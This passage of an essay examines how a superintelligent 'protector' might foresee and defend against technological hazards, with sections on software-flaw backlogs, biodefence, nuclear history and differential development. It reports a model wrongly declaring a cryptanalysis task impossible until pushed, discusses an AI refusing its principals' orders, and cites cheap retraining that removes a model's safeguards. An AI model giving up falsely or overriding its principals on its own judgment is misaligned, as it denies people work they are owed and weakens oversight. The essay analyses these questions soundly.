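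### When both sides have more resources

Superintelligence could also give attackers and defenders far more resources without favouring either. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine how the offence-defence balance (roughly, the effort needed to cause a harm compared with the effort needed to prevent it) changes when both sides increase their effort together. They compare a defender to a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall gives much less than half the protection of a whole one, because the attacker can go through the gap.

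Their clearest model concerns software. A program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender hasn't found it, so on average

useful flaws = A × (1 − D/N)

Suppose the program has 100 flaws. If each side finds ten, the attacker has nine that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to nine if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. Extra effort helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling. Defenders do even better if both sides use similar tools, because the two sides then tend to find the same flaws.

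The pattern appears if defenders can eventually cover every weak point, and if fully covering a point stops an attack there. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the first condition. Suppose each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of hitting its target. On average, ten of 100 missiles would get past 100 interceptors, and 100 of 1,000 would get past 1,000. Defenders can't fill the sky with interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe are more hopeful about defence against drone swarms, because defensive drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, but they think it far from certain that defenders could saturate the air. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

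This is fairly good news for a world with a protector, which could greatly increase defensive effort. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organizations that are slow to adopt new technology, points out that the favourable result assumes companies will invest in defence. If attackers get better tools and a hospital keeps its old software, the hospital is worse off, even though the world's best defenders are safer than before.

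*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that small changes in how quickly defenders detect attackers, relative to how quickly attackers get past defences, correspond to exponential changes in how many attacks a system can withstand. Suppose an attacker has to get through six layers of security and has a one in ten chance of passing each undetected. A million attempts would produce about one success. If faster attackers had a one in five chance at each layer, a million attempts would produce about 64. Defenders have the unusual advantage of being able to slow things down on purpose. A bank, for example, can delay large transfers, lock accounts or require a person's approval before anything risky happens.

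### Software flaws in 2026

AI has sped up the discovery of software flaws much more than their repair. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 per cent of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026. A review by the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), reports that 93,450 flaws had been publicly recorded in 2026 by early November.

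The best public record of the gap between finding software flaws and fixing them comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected organizations access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws itself to the maintainers of open-source programs, many of whom are volunteers. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

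| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to have a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released patches for about three. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no more reports arrived.

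Others give a lower number of repairs. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports VulnCheck's count of only 217 fixed flaws, despite thousands of reports. VulnCheck adds that Anthropic recorded only 15 of those fixes after early September, while it added nearly 12,000 new findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are only the flaws with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger. The 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have published a repair, whether or not they replied to the report. That makes 629 the better measure, although it is still only 12 per cent of the reports. (Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and ends its review by advertising its products.)

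Some of the backlog probably consists of false alarms, since 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went straight to maintainers without outside review. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, according to VulnCheck. The repair rate for genuine flaws must therefore be higher than 12 per cent. But the false alarms that come with rapid discovery also take up time, because somebody has to read each report to find out that it is wrong. Anthropic had nearly 38,000 candidate flaws by November, and outside firms had checked only 6,376 of them. The company says the bottleneck is its "human capacity to validate" findings.

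Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but these figures show that defenders may leave it unrepaired. If defenders repair only 12 per cent of the flaws they find, a defender who finds all 100 flaws in the earlier example still leaves 88 usable by an attacker who also finds them all. Better searching alone would then never bring the defender to the favourable end of the curve.

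Repairs can be much faster when someone takes responsibility for them. Cornelißen runs a small project that has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source programs. The project checks each flaw before reporting it and gives the maintainer evidence, and Cornelißen says maintainers have fixed 80 per cent. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). Neither case is directly comparable to sending thousands of reports to strangers, but together they suggest that the delay comes less from the difficulty of the repairs than from checking reports and getting the right person to act on them.

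So far attackers have made little use of what Glasswing found. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly recorded flaws to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two. That is reassuring about the past seven months, but other people can find the same flaws. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and 1,670 in November. If some of those came from independent searches, attackers with similar models could run such searches too. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027. This will presumably press maintainers to work faster, and leave users exposed if maintainers don't.

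A software patch protects only the computers it is installed on. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the WannaCry attack exploited two months later. The attack still disabled computers in about 150 countries.

### Defences against disease

Biological defences are harder to deploy than software patches, which cost almost nothing to copy, because they have to reach billions of bodies and buildings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about investing heavily in protective technology as a general answer to misuse, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against.

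Their pessimism is most convincing about vaccines and drugs. Each works against a particular germ or family of germs, so an attacker can try to design a germ that it doesn't cover. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, defenders can't cover every weak point because the attacker can keep adding new ones. Defences that don't depend on which germ is used largely avoid this problem. Any airborne disease, for example, has to travel through air that people breathe, and the amount of that air indoors is limited.

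One such defence is far-UVC, ultraviolet light with a wavelength of roughly 200 to 235 nanometres. It damages microbes but hardly penetrates human skin, so lamps can run while people are in the room. In 2022 Ewan Eadie and colleagues kept releasing bacteria into a room-sized chamber and found that five far-UVC lamps reduced the number in the air by about 98 per cent. The lamps also produce some ozone, and there is no evidence yet on the effects of decades of exposure.

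Few buildings have far-UVC lamps. The world has roughly 250 billion square metres of floor space, so covering all of it at one lamp for every 25 square metres would take ten billion lamps. If manufacturers made 100 million a year, that would take a century. Covering the most crowded tenth would take ten years. Far-UVC would therefore be a poor response to a two-year warning, but it could be a good defence if installation started well before any warning.

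Respirators, which filter the air a person breathes, can be distributed faster if they are made in advance. In early 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion in a year. Reusable rubber respirators last for years and need only new filters. At about $30 each, one for every person on Earth would cost $240 billion, less than the United States spent on fire safety in 2014.

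Neither measure has to be perfect. Suppose each person with a new disease would normally infect five others, and three-quarters of infections happen in buildings where lamps prevent 90 per cent of them. Each person then infects about 1.6 others. The disease still spreads, but if each round of infection lasts five days, it takes about six months instead of two to grow from ten cases to a billion. That gives defenders four more months to make a vaccine. If respirators also prevent half of the remaining infections, each person infects only 0.8 others and the outbreak dies out.

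Nielsen mentions more ambitious ideas. One, from Hannu Rajaniemi, who runs a biosecurity company, is a wearable device that would detect a threat in the air and adjust the wearer's immune response to it in real time. Another is to make most buildings much safer. Nielsen credits Carl Shulman with observing that high-security laboratory space costs only a few times as much as property in San Francisco, which suggests that rich countries could afford to do this if biological disasters became common enough.

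All of these defences work best against diseases that spread between people through the air, and would do less against a germ carried by insects, food or water. Ultraviolet light should damage mirror bacteria as easily as ordinary ones, because a molecule and its mirror image absorb unpolarised light equally well, but lamps in offices wouldn't protect forests or wheat fields.

### Hazards that people can only prevent

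For some hazards, no technical defence may exist. Vacuum decay is the clearest case. Bostrom thinks that protecting cities against nuclear explosions may be impossible, in which case his "easy nukes" would be another. Mirror bacteria come close, since people could shelter from them but probably couldn't remove them from the soil and the sea. If a hazard has no defence, the construction time in the window formula is infinite, so the window stays open permanently once someone can cause the harm. Safety then depends on preventing anyone from causing it, either by controlling the materials, equipment or people involved, or by holding back the research itself.

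Prevention also takes time, most of it spent on politics. The first atomic bomb exploded in 1945. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The controls have only partly worked, since nine countries now have nuclear weapons. They worked as well as they did because plutonium and enriched uranium were so hard to make that few countries could build a bomb during the 25 years it took to agree on the rules.

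A new hazard might not be so difficult to cause. If superintelligent research cut the warning time from 20 years to two, governments would have two years to do what took them 25 for nuclear weapons. They could act faster by setting up an inspectorate before they knew what it would inspect, and giving it the legal power to control new materials and equipment as soon as a protector identified a danger.

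## Which hazards a protector must foresee

If a protector had to identify every danger in advance, its task would probably be hopeless. But people have dealt with most technological dangers by fixing things after they went wrong. Nielsen cites air travel as a success of this approach. Crashes are so costly to the industry that it learns from them, and deaths per airline passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years.

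The method also worked, more slowly, for CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Manufacturers began selling them around 1930. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the ozone layer is now recovering. Nielsen groups CFCs with asbestos, DDT and leaded petrol as well-intended inventions whose harms people understood too late. These inventions harmed millions of people, but none threatened civilization.

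### Four tests

A protector could respond to a hazard after its first sign if the hazard passed four tests:

1. The harm starts small, so the first occurrence leaves most of the world intact.
2. It spreads slowly compared with the response.
3. Somebody can detect it early.
4. People can stop it, and can also stop others from repeating it.

If a hazard fails any of these tests, the first sign comes too late, and the protector needs to have foreseen it.

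The first three tests depend on each other. For a harm that doubles at regular intervals,

time to respond = doubling time × log₂(catastrophic size ÷ size when detected)

Suppose health authorities notice a new disease at 1,000 cases, and the number of cases doubles every five days. The disease would reach 80 million cases, or 1 per cent of humanity, after about 81 days, so a response that takes 60 days would come in time. If cases doubled every three days instead, the same response would be too late, because the disease would reach 80 million cases after about 49 days.

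Whether a harm is slow also depends on who has to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines a century of events compressed into a decade, and calculates that the Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to choose his reply. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course. A protector can think faster than Kennedy's advisers could, but it may still have to wait for governments to decide.

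A slow harm can be worse than a fast one if nobody can see it. Bostrom imagines a world in which industry used far more CFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and their effect on the climate was dramatic but delayed. By the time anybody noticed the warming, the gases that caused it would already be in the air.

Bostrom's easy nukes fail the fourth test. The first bomb destroys one city, and everyone notices. But it also shows people what is possible, which he expects to make further attacks more likely.

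A disaster that most people survive persuades them that the danger is real. Bostrom thinks that without such evidence, people may never become willing to take extreme precautions. So even a protector that foresaw a danger perfectly might have to persuade governments to make large sacrifices based only on a forecast.

The table applies the four tests to some of the hazards described so far.

| Hazard | Starts small? | Spreads slowly? | Visible early? | Stoppable after the first sign? | Foresight |
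|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat from industry | Yes | Yes, unless industry doubles within months | Yes | Yes, if governments agree | Useful |
| Engineered virus | Yes | Over weeks or months | With monitoring | Only with defences already in stock | Essential, but only of the general type |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps not | Probably not | Essential |
| Airborne "grey dust" | Yes | No | Barely | Only with defences already in place | Essential |
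| Easy nukes | One city at a time | No | Yes | No | Essential |
| Disarming nuclear strike | No | No | Perhaps | No | Essential |
| Vacuum decay | No | No | No | No | Essential |

How much a protector must foresee depends on the hazard. To prepare for an engineered virus, it needs to know only that someone might release a dangerous airborne germ, because respirators and ultraviolet lamps work against most of them. To prevent vacuum decay, it has to know which experiment would cause it, and it has to know before anyone runs that experiment, because nobody would survive to learn from the result.

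### The argument from a lead

One reply is that a protector needs a scientific lead more than it needs foresight. If it is far ahead of everyone else, it should discover each danger first and can then build a defence before anyone else can cause the harm, even if the discovery came as a surprise. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept something like this for nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late in the acceleration. They see limited value in preparing for it now, presumably because AI could do the work better by then.

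This works only if the lead is longer than the time needed to put a defence in place. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949. According to Bostrom, the Soviet Union would have needed only another year or two without its spies. Even a six-year lead would have been far too short to agree on international controls, which took 25 years.

A protector that leads in research overall could also still be second to some discoveries. Suppose it does 99 per cent of the world's research, and each of 100 hazards is equally likely to turn up anywhere in that research. On average, other people would find one hazard first, and they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one first. The protector would almost always be first to a discovery that depends on a long series of earlier ones. It would be less likely to find a simple recipe first, because somebody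 could stumble on that without knowing much else.

The largest gap in the argument concerns accidents. Whoever leads a field runs each new experiment first, with nobody else's results to learn from. If the experiment carries a hidden risk of destroying the world, a lead only makes the protector more likely to be the one to cause it.

A technological lead might give a careful protector time to study an experiment before running it. But Bostrom points out that the first researcher's caution helps only if less careful researchers don't soon follow with the same technology. A protector that decided against an experiment would still have to stop or warn everyone else who became able to run it.

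Warnings about accidents may be easier to give than warnings about weapons, because hardly anyone wants to die in an accident. Bostrom cites Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, whose account suggests that the physicist Werner Heisenberg told Hitler a nuclear chain reaction might run out of control. This may have further reduced Hitler's interest in the bomb. But if individuals could afford to run a dangerous experiment, a warning about it would also reach the few people who want to destroy the world.

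### Two calculations about bombs

A protector can't learn by trial and error about a hazard whose first occurrence would be final, so it has to rely on theory. Two predictions by American bomb scientists show how relying on theory can succeed or fail.

The first was that a nuclear explosion would not start a fusion reaction that spread through the air or the oceans. Edward Teller had raised the worry that it might, because the explosion would be hotter than anything in the Earth's history. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the laboratory at Los Alamos, ordered the calculations.

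Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a 1946 report. Their main concern was nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. For the reaction to spread, fusing nitrogen would have to release energy faster than the hot gas lost it. They chose assumptions that favoured ignition and found that, however hot the gas became, it would still lose energy, mostly as radiation, faster than fusion released it.

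They were right, but they did not claim certainty. In the closing lines, which Bostrom quotes, they call it "unreasonable to expect" that the reaction could spread, but they also call further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment. By then the United States had exploded several nuclear bombs.

The second prediction was the yield of Castle Bravo, a bomb the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in March 1954. The designers estimated 6 megatons, but they left out lithium-7, one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes. Lithium-7 turned into tritium, a fusion fuel, far faster than they expected, and contributed more of the energy than the other isotope, lithium-6.

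The actual yield, 15 megatons, was about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The explosion destroyed much of the equipment meant to measure it. Fallout poisoned the people of nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Nielsen writes that more than a thousand people were seriously exposed to radiation, and that the number of deaths is still in dispute.

Both Bostrom and Nielsen are thankful that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation rather than the one about igniting the atmosphere. Luck may have played a part, but the two calculations also had different purposes. The atmospheric calculation tested whether a fire could start even in the worst case, while the designers of Castle Bravo made a best estimate. Their range of 4 to 8 megatons evidently covered uncertainty about the reactions they had included, but not the possibility that they had left one out.

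A worst-case calculation would have counted all the lithium as fuel. More than half of it was lithium-7, so the estimate would have risen proportionally from 6 megatons to more than 12. A protector could insist on worst-case calculations for any experiment that might end in disaster, but even these would include only the processes that somebody has thought of.

### What greater intelligence would fix

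A superintelligence would probably not have overlooked lithium-7. It could list every isotope in the bomb and check how each might react with every particle present. It would also make fewer arithmetic errors and catch more of the ones it made.

A superintelligence would have more trouble with missing data. Physicists in 1954 couldn't calculate from basic theory how readily lithium-7 turns into tritium, so they had to measure it. A superintelligence might have needed the measurement too, but it could have got it safely by firing neutrons at a small sample of lithium in a laboratory. Small experiments like this can supply the numbers needed for the calculation, so theory has to replace only the dangerous trial.

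Small experiments help less if the danger appears only under the full conditions. No laboratory sample could show what happens at energies where the known laws of physics no longer hold. Even a perfect reasoner could be wrong if it didn't know a relevant law, as Lord Kelvin was wrong about the age of the Earth because he didn't know about radioactivity. A small chance of such an error can be greater than the total risk estimated in a safety calculation.

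A protector who doesn't know what might go wrong can still look for clues that an experiment deserves extra study. Bostrom thinks a hidden risk of disaster is more likely to be significant when a technology disturbs nature in a new way or creates conditions that have never existed. Teller's concern about the atmosphere began with this kind of clue.

The rule would also produce many false alarms. Physicists have cooled atoms to less than a billionth of a degree above absolute zero, far colder than any known natural place, without causing harm. A protector that stopped every experiment that created new conditions would stop much of physics.

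### Looking for dangers creates knowledge of them

A protector can't foresee a dangerous invention in detail without working out at least part of how to make it. Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information, for example because it helps somebody cause harm. He notes that risk assessment can itself increase risk in this way.

Nielsen faced this problem when he published *Which Future?*, the text of a talk. He left out the talk's section on particular viruses that could cause pandemics. Everything in it was public knowledge, but he saw no good reason to gather the details in one place. He also complains that critics can dismiss a warning as vague if it omits the details and as irresponsible if it includes them.

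He adds that several moderately worrying discoveries can combine into something much worse. A protector looking for these combinations has to assemble them itself, so it may create a danger that was not in any single published paper.

In the easy-nukes story, Szilard must choose between explaining the danger and asking for silence without giving a reason. His dilemma closely resembles what happened in reality. In early 1939 he asked other physicists to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Some refused because they wanted their work in the journals or thought science should always be open. That spring a group in Paris published measurements suggesting that a chain reaction was possible.

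American physicists largely stopped publishing on fission in 1940, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on the subject had disappeared from Western journals. He concluded that the Americans were probably working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

Secrecy may still have done some good. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists wrongly concluded that graphite wouldn't work and relied on heavy water, which was scarce.

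Bostrom thinks later attempts at self-censorship in science have mostly been half-hearted and ineffective. When some scientists tried to hold back research on bird flu, the controversy may have drawn more attention to the results than publication would have. But he points out that if anyone has successfully suppressed a discovery, the public may never have heard of it, so the known failures could be a misleading sample.

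A protector could keep secrets better than a community of physicists. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI negotiators could share secrets, report only the final agreement and then forget everything else. In the same way, a protector could study a weapon, keep only the design of the defence and delete the rest.

The defence might still reveal the danger. If governments suddenly banned a common material, clever people would try to work out why. A general defence such as better air filters reveals much less, because it would be useful against many threats.

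Whether to search also depends on how likely others are to find the danger anyway. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that others will find a weapon in the next ten years. If a protector looks for it first, it can usually prepare a defence in time, which cuts the risk from their discovery to 1 per cent. But the search adds a 2 per cent chance that the protector's findings will leak before the defence is ready. Searching then reduces the total risk from 5 to about 3 per cent.

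If others had only a 0.5 per cent chance of finding the weapon, searching would cut this to 0.1 per cent but add the same 2 per cent chance of a leak, so the total risk would more than quadruple. (These numbers are invented.) A protector should therefore look hardest for the dangers that others are close to finding, and may do better not to search for the most obscure ones.

### HAWK

Cryptographers search for weaknesses in each other's designs, and in 2026 an AI did so very successfully with HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand attack by future quantum computers. A digital signature proves who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate to become an American standard and had survived two years of expert review.

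Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reports that the company's Mythos model found a much better cryptographic attack. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. One researcher, who was not an expert in the relevant area of cryptography, gave occasional guidance.

HAWK relies on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice would permit an attack, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one efficiently. Mythos found one, and Straznickas and Weis (2026) show how to use it to recover a secret key by repeatedly solving a standard lattice problem. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps in an attack fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but they would need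 keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers had intended.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack privately in June and published it in July. NIST, the American standards agency, now lists HAWK as withdrawn by its designers. It was a candidate until 29 July, the day after publication, according to the slides of a talk called *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026).

Finding the attack on HAWK was close to the best possible outcome of a search for dangers. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no one at risk, and the designers could remove the problem by withdrawing the scheme. A protector that discovered an easy way to make a deadly virus would have no similar fix, because it could not change the biology that made the virus possible.

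The weakness in HAWK was also one that people were close to finding. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, as saying that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on an attack himself, believes that only one modest step was missing. The university adds that a human reached similar results later the same week. Searching for a danger makes most sense when people are already close to finding it, but this example also suggests that an AI's lead over human experts can be short.

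The same project shows how a capable AI can miss a danger. Two copies of Mythos worked on the main idea behind the HAWK attack. One rejected it as infeasible, and the model found the attack only because the other copy kept working. When Anthropic asked the model to improve the best attacks on a simplified form of AES, a widely used cipher, it at first insisted that this was impossible. It succeeded only after researchers told it several times to keep looking for hard results. A protector that gave up so easily when looking for hazards might declare a dangerous experiment safe.

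Checking the answer can also take longer than finding it. The model found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked. They weren't cryptographers, so experts might have been faster. But if people have to approve a protector's warnings before governments act, checking them would use up some of the warning time.

Anthropic leaves open what researchers should do if a model breaks a cipher that people rely on. Publishing the attack would expose users until they switched to something else, which can take many years. Researchers published a serious theoretical attack on SHA-1, a method for checking that data has not changed, in 2005, and NIST plans to finish retiring it by the end of 2030. Keeping the attack secret would leave users exposed to anyone who found it independently.

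### Unknown unknowns

Dangers that nobody has imagined are the hardest to prepare for. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that most of the technological developments ahead may be ones nobody has imagined. It says that many of the major challenges in its imagined decade after 1925 "were not even close to foreseeable in advance", even for someone who tried hard.

The atomic bomb shows why. In 1925 nobody had discovered the neutron, the particle that makes a nuclear chain reaction possible. On the compressed calendar, physicists would discover it after about eight months and test a bomb in early 1927. If a government had asked its best scientists in January 1925 to list the weapons of the next few years, none could have explained how an atomic bomb would work.

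H. G. Wells had, however, foreseen atomic bombs in outline in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which Szilard read the year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A government that took Wells seriously could have planned for bombs that destroy whole cities. But it would not have known to control uranium, which turned out to be the most effective way to limit how many countries could build them.

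One reply is that a superintelligence would forecast far better than people did in 1925. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to outperform the best human forecasters and to build a track record that people can check. Developers might train it on information in date order, so that it predicts the events of 2016 using only what people knew by the end of 2015, though MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that this exact method might not work well. Researchers could test whether it foresees hazards in the same way, by giving it only the physics of 1932 and checking whether it predicts the atomic bomb.

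This reply is strong where the clues already exist but people have failed to put them together. Szilard's idea came only a year and a half after the discovery of the neutron, and a superintelligence might have had it the same day. The reply is weaker where the first clue comes from an experiment that nobody has run.

A protector would also have a harder forecasting task than the people of 1925, who were trying to predict human science. It would have to predict the discoveries of superintelligences, including its own. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge in detail, because knowing today exactly what we will discover tomorrow would mean discovering it today. Like Wells, a protector could predict that a capability would arrive without knowing how it would work, but that may not be enough to identify the dangerous experiment.

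A protector's record as a forecaster would be least informative about the worst dangers. Nobody can check predictions of human extinction against past cases, so people would have to judge the protector by how well it had predicted smaller dangers. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that trust earned on questions with clear answers could extend to harder ones. That seems reasonable for dangers that resemble past ones, but less so for dangers that depend on new physics.

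A protector also could not easily tell when its list of hazards was complete. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* offers a guess that at least half of the dangers that could destroy a galactic civilization remain undiscovered. It doubts that even a superintelligence could prove that certain dangers do not exist, such as an idea harmful and contagious enough to bring a civilization down.

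Very good foresight may still leave a large risk. Suppose a protector's research programme includes 50 experiments that would destroy the world, and the protector has an independent 99 per cent chance of recognizing each one in time. The chance that it misses at least one is about 39 per cent.

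## Choosing what to discover, and in what order

A protector that recognizes a dangerous experiment doesn't have to run it. Since it would do much of the research itself, it could leave some lines of research alone, or build defences before pursuing them. Human scientists find this hard, because thousands of laboratories choose their own projects and race each other to publish. This control over what to study, and when, is the best reason to think that superintelligent science might be safer than ours despite its speed.

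The argument has three premises:

1. The protector recognizes a dangerous line of research before following it far enough to do harm.
2. Its principals accept the delay.
3. Nobody else pursues the same line in the meantime.

All three have to hold for every serious hazard. If each held for 90 per cent of hazards, independently of the others, all three would hold for only about 73 per cent.

Even a protector that foresees a danger may not be free to avoid it. If it is aligned only with its principals, they can insist that it develop a weapon it has warned them about. If it is aligned with humanity and refuses, they could replace it with one that obeys. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend working out in advance what AI should do in unusual, high-stakes cases. They give the example of a US President issuing an order that may conflict with the Constitution,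 and ask how confident an AI must be before it refuses. Developers would face the same question about dangerous research. Requiring certainty would mean that the AI helps cause some disasters, but letting it refuse on any suspicion would block a great deal of medical research.

### Differential technological development

Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on destructive self-replicating machines could be fatal. People have more influence over how fast technologies arrive, and in what order, so Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous ones and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that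 reduce the dangers posed by other technologies.

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They advise governments and funders to consider how technologies change each other's risks, instead of judging each one separately. A safety technology makes a risky technology itself less dangerous (better brakes for cars), a defensive technology limits the harm it does (ambulances), and a substitute provides similar benefits with less risk (trains).

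Suppose biologists are looking for better ways to engineer viruses that carry gene therapies into patients' cells, and some of what they learn might also help someone make a dangerous virus. One substitute would be tiny particles of fat, which can carry the genes but can't reproduce. One defence would be installing far-UVC lamps in the most crowded buildings. The table compares two orders in which these technologies might arrive, with invented dates.

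| | If nobody intervenes | In the protector's order |
|---|---|---|
| Fat particles (substitute) | Year 7 | Year 3 |
| Lamps in crowded buildings (defence) | Year 10 | Year 6 |
| Advanced virus engineering (hazard) | Year 4 | Year 8 |

If nobody intervenes, the world is exposed for six years. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of a catastrophe in that time is about 6 per cent. In the protector's order the world is never exposed, and most patients get their treatment a year sooner. But if fat particles don't work for one patient in five, those patients wait until year 8 instead of year 4.

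The plan still helps if it partly fails. If a rival develops the virus engineering in year 5, the world is exposed for one year instead of six. The substitute also makes such a rival less likely, because the dangerous method is less profitable once most patients have another treatment. Besides choosing the right research, somebody has to build more lamp factories to have the lamps in place by year 6.

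### Knowledge with two uses

Chemists can make mirror-image drugs without making mirror bacteria, so people can have most of the benefits of mirror-life research without the hazard. Benefits and hazards are often harder to separate, as Nielsen argues with the example of quantum mechanics and nuclear weapons.

His example is weaker than it looks. By 1927 physicists had worked out most of quantum mechanics, including the part that semiconductors needed. A bomb also required the discoveries of the neutron in 1932 and fission in 1938. A protector in charge of all physics could have allowed the theory and postponed the experiments on uranium, though that would have meant forgoing nuclear power and some medical treatments. But nobody had that authority, and by the mid-1930s laboratories in several countries were bombarding uranium with neutrons.

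A harmless project can also produce a hazard that nobody was looking for. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that while trying to control mouse plagues with a virus that would make mice infertile, they had accidentally made a form of mousepox that killed even many vaccinated mice. A protector might have predicted this, but only by examining a pest-control project as carefully as a weapons programme.

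If a protector can't separate useful knowledge from dangerous knowledge, it could withhold both and release only the products. It might give doctors a drug but not the model of the immune system that led to it. Doctors and regulators would then have to trust results they couldn't fully check. The arrangement would also give the protector's principals sole access to everything it had learned, including how to make weapons.

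### Nielsen's case against relying on alignment

Nielsen argues that aligning individual systems won't keep humanity safe, because other people will build systems without the same restrictions. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a simple goal, and answers can be checked against nature, whereas restrictions on dangerous knowledge depend on people agreeing what to restrict. Armed forces are unlikely to accept an AI that withholds dangerous facts from them, and so are many open-source developers and idealists who value truth for its own sake.

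Nielsen argues that people can cheaply remove a model's restrictions, citing a 2023 study by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues. They found that a few hundred dollars' worth of retraining made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Nielsen also expects several parties to build superintelligences with conflicting aims, unless one organization comes to dominate the world.

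He also thinks alignment research brings this situation closer. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI on people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano began developing the method in the mid-2010s, and it later made ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass product. ChatGPT's success then drew enormous amounts of money and talent into the race to build superintelligence.

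Nielsen compares alignment researchers to a swimmer with Olympic hopes who decides to strengthen weak arms. Stronger arms help at first, but a swimmer who trains nothing else will eventually get worse. He accepts that a safe superintelligence has to be aligned, but he complains that companies will always pay for alignment because it improves their products, while nobody pays enough for the institutions and defences that the rest of society needs.

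It is hard to test whether alignment research sped up the race, because companies might have found another way to make chatbots polite. The claim that others will build unrestricted systems has better support, at least for models that anyone can download. Cost may be a barrier to building the most capable systems for a while. Nielsen expects the first superintelligence to be extremely expensive and later ones to be cheap, so if the first were a protector, it would have some time to prepare for the others.

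One reply to Nielsen is that a superintelligence able to discover a dangerous technology should also be able to see that it is dangerous. Its developers could align it with a rule such as "don't develop technologies that our institutions can't cope with". People have shown this kind of foresight. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction five years before anyone discovered fission, and biologists warned about mirror bacteria at least a decade before anyone was likely to make them.

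This is a good answer to the fear that a protector's own research would lead to ruin, if the protector's foresight is good enough. It supports the premise that a protector can recognize danger. But Nielsen mainly objects to the premise that nobody else will pursue the dangerous research, and a well-chosen rule for one AI doesn't bind an AI that somebody else has built.

Nielsen's colleague Steve Byrnes says that alignment really would be the goal if a "singleton", a single power, came to dominate the world. Nielsen answers that alignment would still be only part of the goal, and a part that companies already pay for, though he calls the issue "genuinely very complicated". Byrnes seems right that a singleton could prevent rival research by force. The outcome would then depend on how well one system recognized danger and on what its principals wanted.

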